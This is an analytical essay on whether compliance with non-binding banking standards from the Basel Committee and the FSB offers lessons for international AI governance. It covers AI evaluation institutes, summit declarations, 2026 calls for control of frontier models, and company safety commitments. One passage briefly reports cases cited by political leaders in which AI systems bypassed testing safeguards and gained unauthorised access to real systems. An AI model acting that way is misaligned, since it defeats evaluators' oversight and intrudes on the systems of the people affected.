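# What compliance with non-binding financial standards implies for international AI governance

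## The financial standard-setters and the bodies that coordinate on AI

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets international standards for banks. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial authorities and standard-setters for the G20, a forum of large economies. Neither body can make law, and no treaty obliges states to follow what they agree. States have still largely written the two bodies' standards into national rules, which makes finance a common example of international cooperation that works without a treaty.

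Since 2023, governments have also used non-binding instruments to try to coordinate on advanced artificial intelligence: declarations at summits, written promises by companies, and a network of government institutes that test AI models. How far anyone will keep to these is an open question, and the record of compliance with financial standards is one of the few sources of evidence. That evidence applies to AI only if whatever made states follow the Basel standards is also present in AI.

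### Soft law, treaties and national rules

Lawyers use the term soft law for written international standards or commitments that are not legally binding but are meant to guide conduct. States that ratify a treaty, by contrast, accept an obligation under international law. If one of them breaks it, the other parties can demand that it stop, claim reparation and sometimes take it to court. A state that ignores a soft-law standard has done nothing unlawful, and other states can do little more than complain, publish a poor rating of its compliance or treat its banks with suspicion.

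Soft law also differs from the domestic law that copies it, even when the wording is nearly identical. In 1988 the Basel Committee agreed on a minimum capital ratio of 8 percent. A capital ratio is a bank's loss-absorbing capital divided by its assets, usually weighted by risk, so a bank with 100 million euros of risk-weighted assets needs 8 million euros of capital. The European Union's Capital Requirements Regulation now includes that minimum. A bank in Frankfurt that falls below it breaks EU law, and its supervisor can stop its dividends or eventually withdraw its licence. If the EU lowered the figure to 6 percent, it would depart from the Basel standard but break no international obligation, because the standard does not legally bind legislators.

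So two separate acts lie behind the phrase "banks comply with Basel". A state adopted the standard, and then a bank obeyed the state.

### The Basel Committee

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich industrial countries, set up the Committee at the end of 1974. In June of that year, the German authorities had closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank with a large foreign-exchange business, at the end of the German working day. Its trading partners had already paid it in Deutsche marks but never received the dollars they were due in New York, so a supervisory decision in Germany caused losses at banks in other countries.

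The Committee now has 45 members, all central banks or bank supervisors, from 28 jurisdictions that include the United States, China and the EU. Under its charter, it has no supranational authority and its decisions have no legal force. It decides by consensus. But members commit to each other that they will put the standards into effect at home by an agreed date and let other members review how they did it. A small secretariat, staffed largely by officials on loan from the members, works at the Bank for International Settlements, an institution in Basel that central banks own.

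A group of experts drafts a standard. The Committee publishes the draft for comment, revises it and adopts it, and a higher body of governors and heads of supervision endorses the major decisions. The final text sets a date by which members should have it in force. Banks have no legal duty to follow the standard until their own jurisdiction has put it into law or regulation, and the process for doing so varies. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies already have the statutory power to set capital requirements, so they can propose a rule, take comments and issue it without a vote in Congress. In the EU, the European Commission proposes legislation, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments can amend.

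In the United States, the officials who agree on a standard in Basel are often the same officials who then write the rule, or their close colleagues, so they do not have to persuade another ministry that the standard is a good idea. This arrangement is far from universal, since officials in the EU have to persuade a legislature.

The Committee publishes reports on which members have adopted which standards. Since 2012, teams of officials from other member jurisdictions have also compared a member's national rules with the Basel text and graded how closely they match. This is a form of peer review, in which members assess one another's conduct against an agreed standard.

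### The Financial Stability Board

G20 leaders created the FSB in April 2009, during the financial crisis, by expanding a smaller forum that the G7 countries had founded in 1999. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and territories and the EU, along with organisations such as the International Monetary Fund and standard-setters such as the Basel Committee. Because finance ministries are members, the FSB is closer to elected governments than the Basel Committee is.

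The Financial Stability Board (FSB) leaves most of the detailed standards to other bodies. It looks for weaknesses across the financial system, decides which problems the standard-setters should address, monitors how states respond, and reports to the G20. Its decisions are not binding, and its charter creates no legal rights or obligations. In 2013 it became an association under Swiss law, which lets it sign contracts and hire people but gives it no authority over anyone. Its secretariat is at the Bank for International Settlements.

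Every year the FSB publishes a list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, using a scoring method that the Basel Committee designed. The list has no legal effect, but being on it can still cost a bank money. The authorities in the bank's home jurisdiction, the state where it is based and chiefly supervised, have committed to require extra capital from listed banks, and they do so under their own law.

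### AI institutes and their Network

The nearest counterpart to a bank supervisor in AI is the AI institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models or studies their risks. The United Kingdom announced the first in late October 2023, and the United States followed within a week. The British AI Safety Institute has since become the AI Security Institute, and the American institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

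The AI bodies' main work is evaluation, which means structured testing of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be stopped from doing. Evaluators might, for example, ask a model to break into a simulated computer network and record how far it gets. They are most interested in frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. For access before release, they mostly depend on the companies that train these models, known as frontier developers. They are therefore only a loose counterpart to bank supervisors, who can inspect a bank's books without its goodwill.

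The institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) dates the Network's founding to November 2024 and lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, which sits on the Basel Committee, is not among them.

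The idea came from a summit in Seoul six months before the launch, where ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent. Germany and Italy signed but have no seats of their own in the Network, though the EU has one. Kenya joined without having signed. The UK government announced at the time that the participants would share information about models, including their limitations, capabilities and risks, and would monitor harms and safety incidents.

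That remit was ambitious, and the members later described a narrower one. They met in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside a large AI research conference, and confirmed the new name, with the United Kingdom as Network Coordinator. By then the UK government described the network's purpose as shared scientific understanding and internationally recognised methods of measurement. It no longer listed exchanging information about particular models or monitoring incidents. This description comes from a press release, not a charter, and the institutes may well exchange such information in private.

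The members' agreements so far fit that purpose. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of consensus. Among them are that evaluators should fix their objective before they start, report their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the test, state their uncertainty, check test transcripts for errors, and consider how a model behaves in different languages. The members left harder questions open: which results are too dangerous to publish, how much freedom a standard report template should allow, and how to test a whole AI system as opposed to the model inside it. As coordinator, the UK undertook to turn the shared lessons into more detailed guidance during 2026.

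A Basel standard sets out what national authorities should require of banks and by when. The Network's points of consensus are advice on method from evaluators to other evaluators. They include no deadline and no promise by any member to write them into national rules. However, the Network is two years old, and the Basel Committee was about fourteen when it agreed on its first capital ratio.

Membership does not seem to guarantee access to models either. In October 2026 the Trump administration lifted a block on American laboratories giving the British institute early access for safety testing, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). The block had been in place even though both governments belong to the Network.

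### The summits, 2023 to 2026

While the institutes worked on method, heads of government and ministers produced political texts. These texts make up most of the summit commitments, which are the non-binding pledges that states, companies or both have made at international AI meetings since 2023.

- Bletchley Park, England, 1–2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised substantial risks from deliberate misuse and from unintended loss of control, in the summary of Computer Weekly, a British trade paper, and they agreed to cooperate and share information. They promised little that anyone could check.
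- Seoul, 21–22 May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration, to which they annexed the statement of intent on safety science, as the text in Digital Watch's *Seoul declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* shows. A larger group of 27 countries and the EU issued a ministerial statement. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*, they expected the institutes to share evaluation data sets and work towards compatible testing guidelines, and they listed factors for judging how risky a frontier model is. Sixteen companies separately promised to publish how they would manage severe risks.
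- Paris, 10–11 February 2025. The emphasis moved to access, openness and economic benefit. Signatories listed priorities that included smaller digital divides and less concentrated markets, as reported in HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. China and the EU signed and the United States and Britain did not, according to MIA's *US and UK opt out of international call for regulated AI use* (2025). The Czech outlet Aktuálně.cz, in *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*, counted 61 countries and reported a speech in which US Vice President J. D. Vance warned against regulation that could hold the technology back.
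- New Delhi, February 2026. The Network's members planned to use the India AI Impact Summit to compare lessons and settle priorities for their next phase, the AI Security Institute wrote beforehand. Smaller groupings used the occasion as well. The Canadian and Norwegian ministers responsible for AI met there on 19 February, and the Norwegian government's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026) came out of that meeting.

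The membership of these groups changes often. The United States signed the AI summit statements in 2023 and 2024 but not the one in Paris, which China signed. Basel standards, by contrast, are addressed to the same 28 jurisdictions each time, so a member that drops out of one is conspicuous.

### The Call of September 2026

On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a short statement outside the summit series (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The signatories cited recent cases in which AI systems had bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems.

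They then called on companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who get enough access to judge the risks. They called on governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make expertise and trusted evaluation available to countries in every region. They also asked United Nations member states to build on existing mechanisms and explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability levels.

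The launch list has 22 names, representing 20 states and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as President of the Commission. The other states are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the number as 21 countries and the Commission. Either another state had signed by then or the count included Finland twice.

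The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing at the launch. Australia, Canada, Kenya and Singapore signed, as did the EU through the Commission's president, but the other five of the Network's ten members did not. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed the initiative.

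In the Call, the leaders asked for action, some of it by their own governments, but promised no particular step. They created no agency, named no capability thresholds and set up no testing regime, as the Hindustan Times also noted. Their third demand still matters for a comparison with finance because it describes the kind of permanent standard-setter that banking has and AI lacks.

### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

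Seven weeks later, on 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video. The Élysée calls the outcome the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), while the Dutch government calls it the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). "Paris Declaration" is clearer because it distinguishes the text from the September Call, though it could be mistaken for the Paris summit text of February 2025.

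States and companies signed the same document. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and improve how they share warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promised to disclose known risks and build in ways to shut their models down. Basel has no equivalent joint signature, since banks comment on drafts and lobby hard but do not sign the standard.

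Published lists of the signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil-society organisations. The Dutch government lists nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, leaving out the Japanese developer Sakana AI. All three extra states attended the meeting, but the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, in *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, named them among the participants and counted only six signatories. The declaration remained open, so they may have signed late, or an official may have copied the attendance list. All the lists include at least six states. The wording also differs slightly, in that the French and Dutch versions include verification among the urgent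 tasks and the Canadian version does not.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI appear on both government lists. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. It also reports that the signatories had set no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA thought the text was too weak to be effective. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement contained no timetable or system of sanctions.

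The signatories recognised that the Network could help make evaluation methods and results more comparable, but they did not instruct it to do so. G20 leaders can ask the FSB to work on a financial risk and expect a report at a later summit. The Paris signatories have no similar way to request work from the Network, and only Canada and France among the six undisputed states hold their own seats in it. This may change. Libnanews reported that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, intends to put AI at the forefront of discussions when his country presides over the G20 in 2027, which would bring the subject before the leaders to whom the FSB answers.

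The table compares the two systems as they stood after the Paris meeting.

| | Basel Committee | FSB | The Network | Summit commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 45 central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions | Authorities from 24 countries and territories and the EU, plus international bodies | Nine countries and the EU | Different for each text: 28 countries and the EU at Bletchley, six or nine states and nine or ten companies for the Paris Declaration |
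| Addressee | National authorities, which then regulate banks | National authorities and other standard-setters | Evaluators, chiefly the institutes themselves | States, companies or both |
| Legal status | Not binding; members promise to adopt the standards at home | Not binding; members promise to adopt international standards | Not binding; no promise to adopt anything in national rules | Not binding |
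| Secretariat | Permanent, at the Bank for International Settlements | Permanent, at the Bank for International Settlements | No permanent one announced; the UK coordinates | None in common; host governments publish the texts |
| Monitoring | Public reports on adoption and graded peer reviews | Peer reviews and progress reports to the G20 | Members compare methods; no published reviews of one another | No common procedure; Paris signatories plan a public repository of findings |

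## What compliance means and what the Basel record shows

When people say that states comply with Basel standards, they can mean any of four things. For the 8 percent minimum capital ratio of 1988, these would be:

- Formal adoption: a state writes the minimum into its law or regulations.
- Enforcement in practice: its supervisor checks what banks report and acts against those that fall short.
- Changed conduct: banks hold more capital than they would have held if the Committee had never agreed on a minimum.
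- Achieved aim: fewer banks fail, or their failures do less damage.

A state can adopt a standard without complying with it, and compliance may neither result from the standard nor achieve its purpose. Several East Asian governments adopted international standards after the financial crisis of 1997 but enforced some of them weakly, which the political scientist Andrew Walter (2008) called "mock compliance". A bank may comply with a capital rule by holding 10 percent capital, but only because its creditors insist on it, and it would have done the same without the rule. A bank can also hold all the capital the rule requires and still collapse if regulators set the minimum too low. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, likewise separates compliance from effectiveness.

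Showing that a standard changed conduct is especially hard, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The same problem arises with AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published their plans for severe risks before companies promised at Seoul to do so. The later versions of those plans are therefore weak evidence that the summit changed the three companies' behaviour, although the promise may have made it more awkward for them to stop publishing.

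### High compliance with easy agreements

In the early 1990s a group of political scientists and international lawyers argued that states keep most of their international agreements and that punishment has little to do with it. They attributed most breaches to vague wording, weak administrations or unforeseen social and economic change. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but disputed what followed from it. States choose which agreements to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect each other to break. High compliance might mean that states obey whatever they agree to, or that they only agree to do roughly what they would have done anyway.

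They give the analogy of a school board member who judges music teaching by counting wrong notes at concerts. An orchestra that has lost three-quarters of its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before, because it now plays easier music, Haydn instead of Mahler.

Downs and colleagues measured an agreement's difficulty by its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements bring larger joint gains but make cheating more tempting, so states need heavier penalties to sustain them. In their model, two countries would each charge a 100 percent tariff if they did not cooperate. If they agree on a 5 percent cut, each can deter the other from cheating by threatening to suspend cooperation for two periods after a breach. Threatening a longer suspension supports deeper cuts, but even a threat never to cooperate again supports a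 cut of only about 37 percent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including how much the countries care about the future.

Their historical cases mostly fit. Producers made most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, so high compliance with it is not very informative. When governments agreed on deeper cuts to trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made retaliation against cheats almost automatic. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was unusually ambitious, and its parties broke it repeatedly. The United States, for example, built two aircraft carriers of about 36,000 tons under a limit of 33,000.

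The end of the Cold War fits the argument of Downs and colleagues less well, because Washington and Moscow agreed to large cuts in nuclear weapons with no provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues replied that the Soviet system had since collapsed, so earlier Soviet behaviour was a poor guide to what Moscow would have done without the agreements. They also conceded that their argument fails if states seldom gain by cheating in the areas that matter.

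They were writing about treaties, but soft law gives states even more room to choose. A member of the Basel Committee can refuse to agree to a demanding standard, or agree to it and then adopt a weaker version at home.

### The 1988 accord

The Group of Ten countries had the 1988 accord in force by about the end of 1992, and eventually more than a hundred countries had formally adopted some version of it, most of them without a seat on the Basel Committee. Ortino, in *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Post-crisis International Governance*, describes the same wide adoption for Basel standards in general, but adds that implementation and enforcement varied between countries. He notes that poorer countries outside the Committee had particular reason to be lukewarm, because richer members had designed the standards for their own banking systems.

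The evidence on whether the Basel accord changed banks' conduct is mixed. A working party chaired by Patricia Jackson of the Bank of England reported to the Basel Committee in 1999 that the average capital ratio of large banks in the Group of Ten had risen from 9.3 percent in 1988 to 11.2 percent in 1996. The accord probably caused some of that rise, since weaker banks had to raise capital or shrink. But the average was already above the 8 percent minimum in 1988, so the accord required substantial change only from some banks. The working party could not separate the accord's effect from that of investor pressure.

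The accord also encouraged some harmful conduct. A bank that lent $100 million to a Thai bank needed only $1.6 million in capital against a six-month loan, but $8 million against a two-year loan. The economist Dani Rodrik, whom Ortino quotes, thinks the accord encouraged risky short-term borrowing and may have helped cause the Asian crisis. If he is right, banks that complied fully with the accord still contributed to the risk.

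Rodrik is just as critical of Basel II, the 2004 revision, which relied on credit ratings and large banks' own models to judge risk. Ortino agrees that the standards contributed to the financial crisis that began in 2007, though he reports that many academics and regulators put more blame on poor implementation. Most American banks were still under the 1988 rules when the crisis began, so Basel II can explain only part of it. The disagreement matters because stricter enforcement would have helped if the problem was poor implementation, but would have done little if the standards were too weak.

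### Do countries that comply have sounder banks?

Economists have used another Basel text, the Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision, to look for a link between compliance and soundness. The Committee issued 25 principles in 1997, including on supervisors' independence and their powers over failing banks. Staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank assess countries against them, and researchers can turn the assessments into scores.

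*Does Compliance with Basel Core Principles Bring Any Measurable Benefits?* (2004), by Richard Podpiera of the IMF, used compliance assessments of 65 countries from 1998 to 2002. Countries that complied better had fewer bad loans. Their banks also had smaller gaps between the interest they earned and paid, which suggests more efficient banking. Both results held after he allowed for differences in economic development and conditions.

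Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt of the World Bank and Enrica Detragiache of the IMF found much less in *Basel Core Principles and Bank Risk* (2010). They measured the risk of more than 3,000 banks in 86 countries with a Z-score, which is roughly the number of standard deviations profits would have to fall to wipe out a bank's capital. Neither the overall compliance score nor any of its components had a robust relationship with the Z-score. They also found no relationship between compliance and a Z-score for the whole banking system.

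The later study has the larger sample and an outcome closer to bank failure, so it probably deserves more weight, though a Z-score calculated from accounts in calm years can miss the risks that matter in a crisis. Neither study can rule out that well-run countries tend to have both good assessments and sound banks, so Podpiera's result, while encouraging, does not establish that compliance made any bank safer.

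### The final Basel III package

Basel III is the set of reforms the Committee agreed on after the financial crisis. Its last part, from December 2017, is a harder test for many large banks than the 1988 accord because it limits their freedom to calculate their own risk.

A large bank can often use internal models to set the risk weights on its assets, and it needs less capital when the modeled risk is lower. Under the 2017 package, regulators are to restrict these models and apply an output floor, which keeps a bank's risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5 percent of the standard formulas' result. If the formulas give 100 billion euros and the bank's models give 60 billion, the bank must use 72.5 billion, and its minimum capital at 8 percent rises from 4.8 billion to 5.8 billion. The governors and supervisors who oversee the Committee had said that the package should not significantly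 raise requirements overall, so the burden falls mainly on banks whose models give unusually low results.

Members were to start implementing the package on 1 January 2022. The pandemic delayed the start to 1 January 2023, with five years to phase in the floor, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Prudential Regulation In 2026* (2026). By May 2025, about 70 percent of member jurisdictions had implemented the package or were about to. In early December 2026, almost four years after the revised start date, the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom had still not brought all of it into force.

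In July 2023, US regulators proposed going beyond the Basel text with a plan that would have raised capital requirements by an estimated 16 percent for the bank holding companies it covered (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026). The plan failed because Congress, the banking industry and some of the Federal Reserve's own governors opposed it, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms To Capital Requirements* (2026). The agencies issued new proposals on 19 March 2026. Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* puts their combined effect at a cut of up to 4.8 percent in core capital for the largest banks.

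That cut is not in itself a breach, since Basel sets minimums and American requirements were above them in places. The main deviation is that the regulators rejected the output floor (Wilkes 2026, *Europe's next chore*). They would be stricter than Basel in barring the largest banks from using their own models for ordinary lending. The new approach would be compulsory mainly for the largest banks, which fits a standard written for internationally active ones. On 1 December Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that the Fed expected to finish shortly. Portfolio.hu's *Lazít a Fed* (2026) gives the end of the year as the expected date.

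The EU has applied the final Basel III rules since 1 January 2025, except those on market risk, the risk of losses from trading. It deviates in some details. It keeps a capital discount for loans to smaller businesses, and until the end of 2032 banks can treat companies without credit ratings more leniently when they calculate the output floor.

The European Commission had already postponed the market-risk rules by two years, the longest delay EU law allowed. In June 2026 it adopted a multiplier to offset the rules' effect on capital for three years from 1 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks*. The European Parliament and the Council could still object. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026) described the measure as a delay to see what the United States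 and Britain would do. *EU delays new market risk capital rules for banks by 3 years* (Avcioglu, 2026) quoted the commissioner responsible, Maria Luís Albuquerque, as saying the EU was "maintaining our commitment to the Basel standards". On 3 December, *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (Wilkes, 2026) was still describing likely changes to the final rules.

Britain's main bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, published final rules in *PS1/26* on 20 January 2026. Most take effect on 1 January 2027, a year later than previously planned. In *Basel 3.1*, Bailey, the authority's head of prudential policy, said the rules would not raise overall requirements and that the authority had adapted them in places, for example to support lending to smaller businesses. The rules for banks' own market risk models take effect only on 1 January 2028. The authority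 said in *PRA sets out adjustments to its market risk internal model approach* that it delayed this part to consider how other trading centres were applying the standard.

The longest delays in the EU and Britain are in market risk, where banks compete most directly across borders. Regulators there are unwilling to move before their rivals, which is roughly what Downs and colleagues would expect of a deep agreement with weak penalties. Still, the Basel system has not collapsed. None of the EU, Britain and the United States has renounced the package, most members have adopted it or soon will, and the first American attempt ran into trouble partly because regulators tried to exceed the standard.

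### From finance to AI

The hopeful inference from this record to AI has four steps:

1. States obeyed soft law in finance.
2. Certain conditions explain why they did.
3. Those conditions hold for AI.
4. So states and companies will obey soft law on AI.

If "obeyed" means that states formally adopted the standards, the opening premise is true of the 1988 accord but only partly true of the 2017 package. On the evidence above, it is uncertain whether the standards changed banks' conduct much, and doubtful whether they achieved their aim. Even if AI matched finance perfectly, this record would mainly give reason to expect formal adoption, which is not enough for a government concerned about accidents with frontier models.

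Scholars disagree most about why states complied. Anne-Marie Slaughter, in *A New World Order* (2004), argued that regulators who meet regularly share information, come to trust one another and care about their reputation among their peers, so they can cooperate well without a treaty. Chris Brummer, in *Why Soft Law Dominates International Finance – and Not Trade* (2010), agreed that soft law could work but put more weight on coercion. A state that ignores a financial standard may lose the trust of other regulators, face pressure from international institutions such as the IMF, or find that investors charge its banks more for funding.

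Pierre-Hugues Verdier was more sceptical in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009). He argued that regulators answer to politicians and interest groups at home, so networks do well where states want the same thing and badly where they disagree about who should bear the costs or where each gains by cheating. He thought the 1988 accord resulted from American and British bargaining power as well as expert consensus.

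The recent American experience fits Verdier better than Slaughter. Officials reached an agreement in Basel but lost the argument for it at home. Better Markets, a campaign group, has since sued, accusing Bowman of secretly meeting the heads of large banks to manipulate the new proposals. Perera (2026) reports in *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature* that the Federal Reserve and Bowman asked the court in November to dismiss the case as premature because the rules were still pending. Ortino notes that domestic interests prevail more easily when departing from a standard breaks no law.

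Slaughter's defenders can answer that regulators have kept working from the same text for nine years, despite changes of government and strong lobbying. Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* describes even the looser American proposals as a move towards alignment with international standards. Brummer's account helps explain why many countries outside the Committee adopted the 1988 accord. They had little say in it, but they cared what foreign investors and regulators thought of their banks.

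These explanations lead to different expectations for AI. If Slaughter is right, regular meetings of the Network could matter a great deal even though it has no powers. If Brummer is right, much depends on whether anyone with money at stake cares about compliance. If Verdier is right, the AI institutes should agree on how to report test results, because nobody gains much by cheating, but struggle with any standard that would make a developer hold back a profitable model.

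Whether the conditions hold for AI is a question of fact, and the answer may differ for each condition. Predicting compliance from those answers requires a further assumption. The hopeful argument, that states and companies will comply because the conditions hold, is valid only if the conditions are sufficient for compliance. The pessimistic argument, that they will not comply because AI lacks the conditions, is valid only if the conditions are necessary, meaning that nobody complies without them.

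Evidence from finance alone cannot establish either claim. Banking regulators had several of the supposed conditions at once, including shared expertise, pressure from investors and the backing of powerful states, so it is hard to tell whether they would have complied if one had been missing. Compliance may also have depended on a condition that nobody thinks to list because it is always present in banking. For example, banks fail often enough that every supervisor has seen the damage, whereas AI regulators have not yet had to deal with a catastrophe.

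A single field can still provide counterexamples. The United States has had a seat on the Committee, expert regulators and peer reviews of its rules throughout the period since 2017, and it is still late, so those conditions were evidently not sufficient for prompt compliance with a demanding standard. Counterexamples to the claim that a condition is necessary have to come from other fields. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a non-binding arrangement on missile exports that began in 1987, may be one. Its members have written its guidelines into their national export controls without investors rewarding them for it. This suggests states can sometimes follow soft law without market discipline, meaning pressure from investors, customers, insurers or counterparties that makes unsafe conduct costly.

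A more modest claim is that each condition makes compliance more likely. The best evidence for this comes from differences within finance, such as countries or periods in which a condition was weak and compliance was lower. For AI, a condition counts as present if the mechanism that worked in finance already affects the states and companies that matter most, including the United States and the leading frontier developers. It counts as partly present if the mechanism affects only some of them or exists in a weaker form, and as absent if AI has no comparable mechanism.

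A permanent secretariat, for instance, would count as partly present because the Network has a coordinator but no announced permanent staff. If a condition is absent, the comparison with finance gives one less reason to expect compliance, but another mechanism could still serve the same purpose.

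## Standards for regulators and promises by companies

When the members of the Basel Committee agree on a standard, they promise one another how they will regulate their banks, but the banks make no promises. AI companies, however, have signed several of the summit commitments in their own names. If a company breaks one of these commitments, that does not necessarily mean any state has failed to act, and usually no public authority can force the company to comply.

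### From text to firm

A standard on bank capital and a promise on AI safety pass through similar stages before they affect what a firm does, but different people are in charge of those stages.

| Stage | Basel capital standard | Company promise on AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on the text | Supervisors from 28 jurisdictions | Companies, usually with a host government |
| Turning it into working rules | Each jurisdiction's legislature or regulators | Each company, in its own safety policy |
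| Checking | Supervisors with a right to inspect the bank | Company staff, and any outside evaluators the company lets in |
| Correcting | Supervisors, who can stop dividends or withdraw a licence | The company's managers |
| Changing the rules later | The jurisdiction, under its own legal procedures | The company |

Either chain can break at any stage. In finance, the American plan to drop the output floor is a break at the second stage, because officials agreed to the standard and then declined to write all of it into their rules. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender, in March 2023 involved a break at a later stage. In a review the following month, the Federal Reserve found that its supervisors had noticed some of the bank's weaknesses but had not done enough to make it fix them. The supervisors had the power to act, though, and Congress could ask them why they had been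 slow.

There may be nobody outside a company to ask whether it has kept a promise. Around the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four large developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The institute could not compel them to provide it. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible British department whether voluntary commitments were enough, the department responded by praising the new commitments made in Seoul.

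*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of several ways of governing AI, rates voluntary commitments as failing on four of six dimensions and strained on the other two. Its main criticism is that companies write the commitments, define the risks and choose the tests, and answer to no forum for their safety decisions. This criticism fits most of the promises below, though less so in Europe, where some of them now overlap with legal duties.

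### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other seven were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. Four more companies joined later, according to METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

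The companies' central duty was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. Each company was to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless it reduced them, explain how it would stay below those thresholds, and describe what it would do if a model crossed one. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

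That last promise is demanding because it could require a company to give up its best product. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate". By contrast, a bank must get its supervisor's approval before using its own risk models to calculate its capital requirements. The Seoul signatories also reserved the right to change their approach, provided they publicly gave their reasons.

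*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, gives the deadline as 10 February 2025. In early 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed eleven companies that had published a framework, though xAI's was a draft, and seven that had not. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. By December 2025, METR had added only Nvidia, a late joiner, to the list of companies with a published framework. That list still did not include Mistral AI, Zhipu AI, Inflection AI or the Technology Innovation Institute. Neither tally gives publication dates, but no more than ten of the original sixteen companies can have met the deadline.

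METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that three of those ten had detailed policies before Seoul. The other seven are therefore better evidence that the summit had an effect. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in the ten days before the deadline, which probably explains the timing.

Companies had promised more than publishing a document, though publication was the easiest part to check. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, concluded that most signatories had fallen short on at least one component of the promise. It named Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, according to its press release in Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). A company could therefore appear in METR's list of published frameworks and still fall short in the Midas Project's assessment.

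### Scoring the companies

The most detailed study of whether companies kept their promises concerns an earlier set. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen companies, on matters such as testing, security and public reporting, and Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had met each one. Two of the researchers scored every case separately and initially agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

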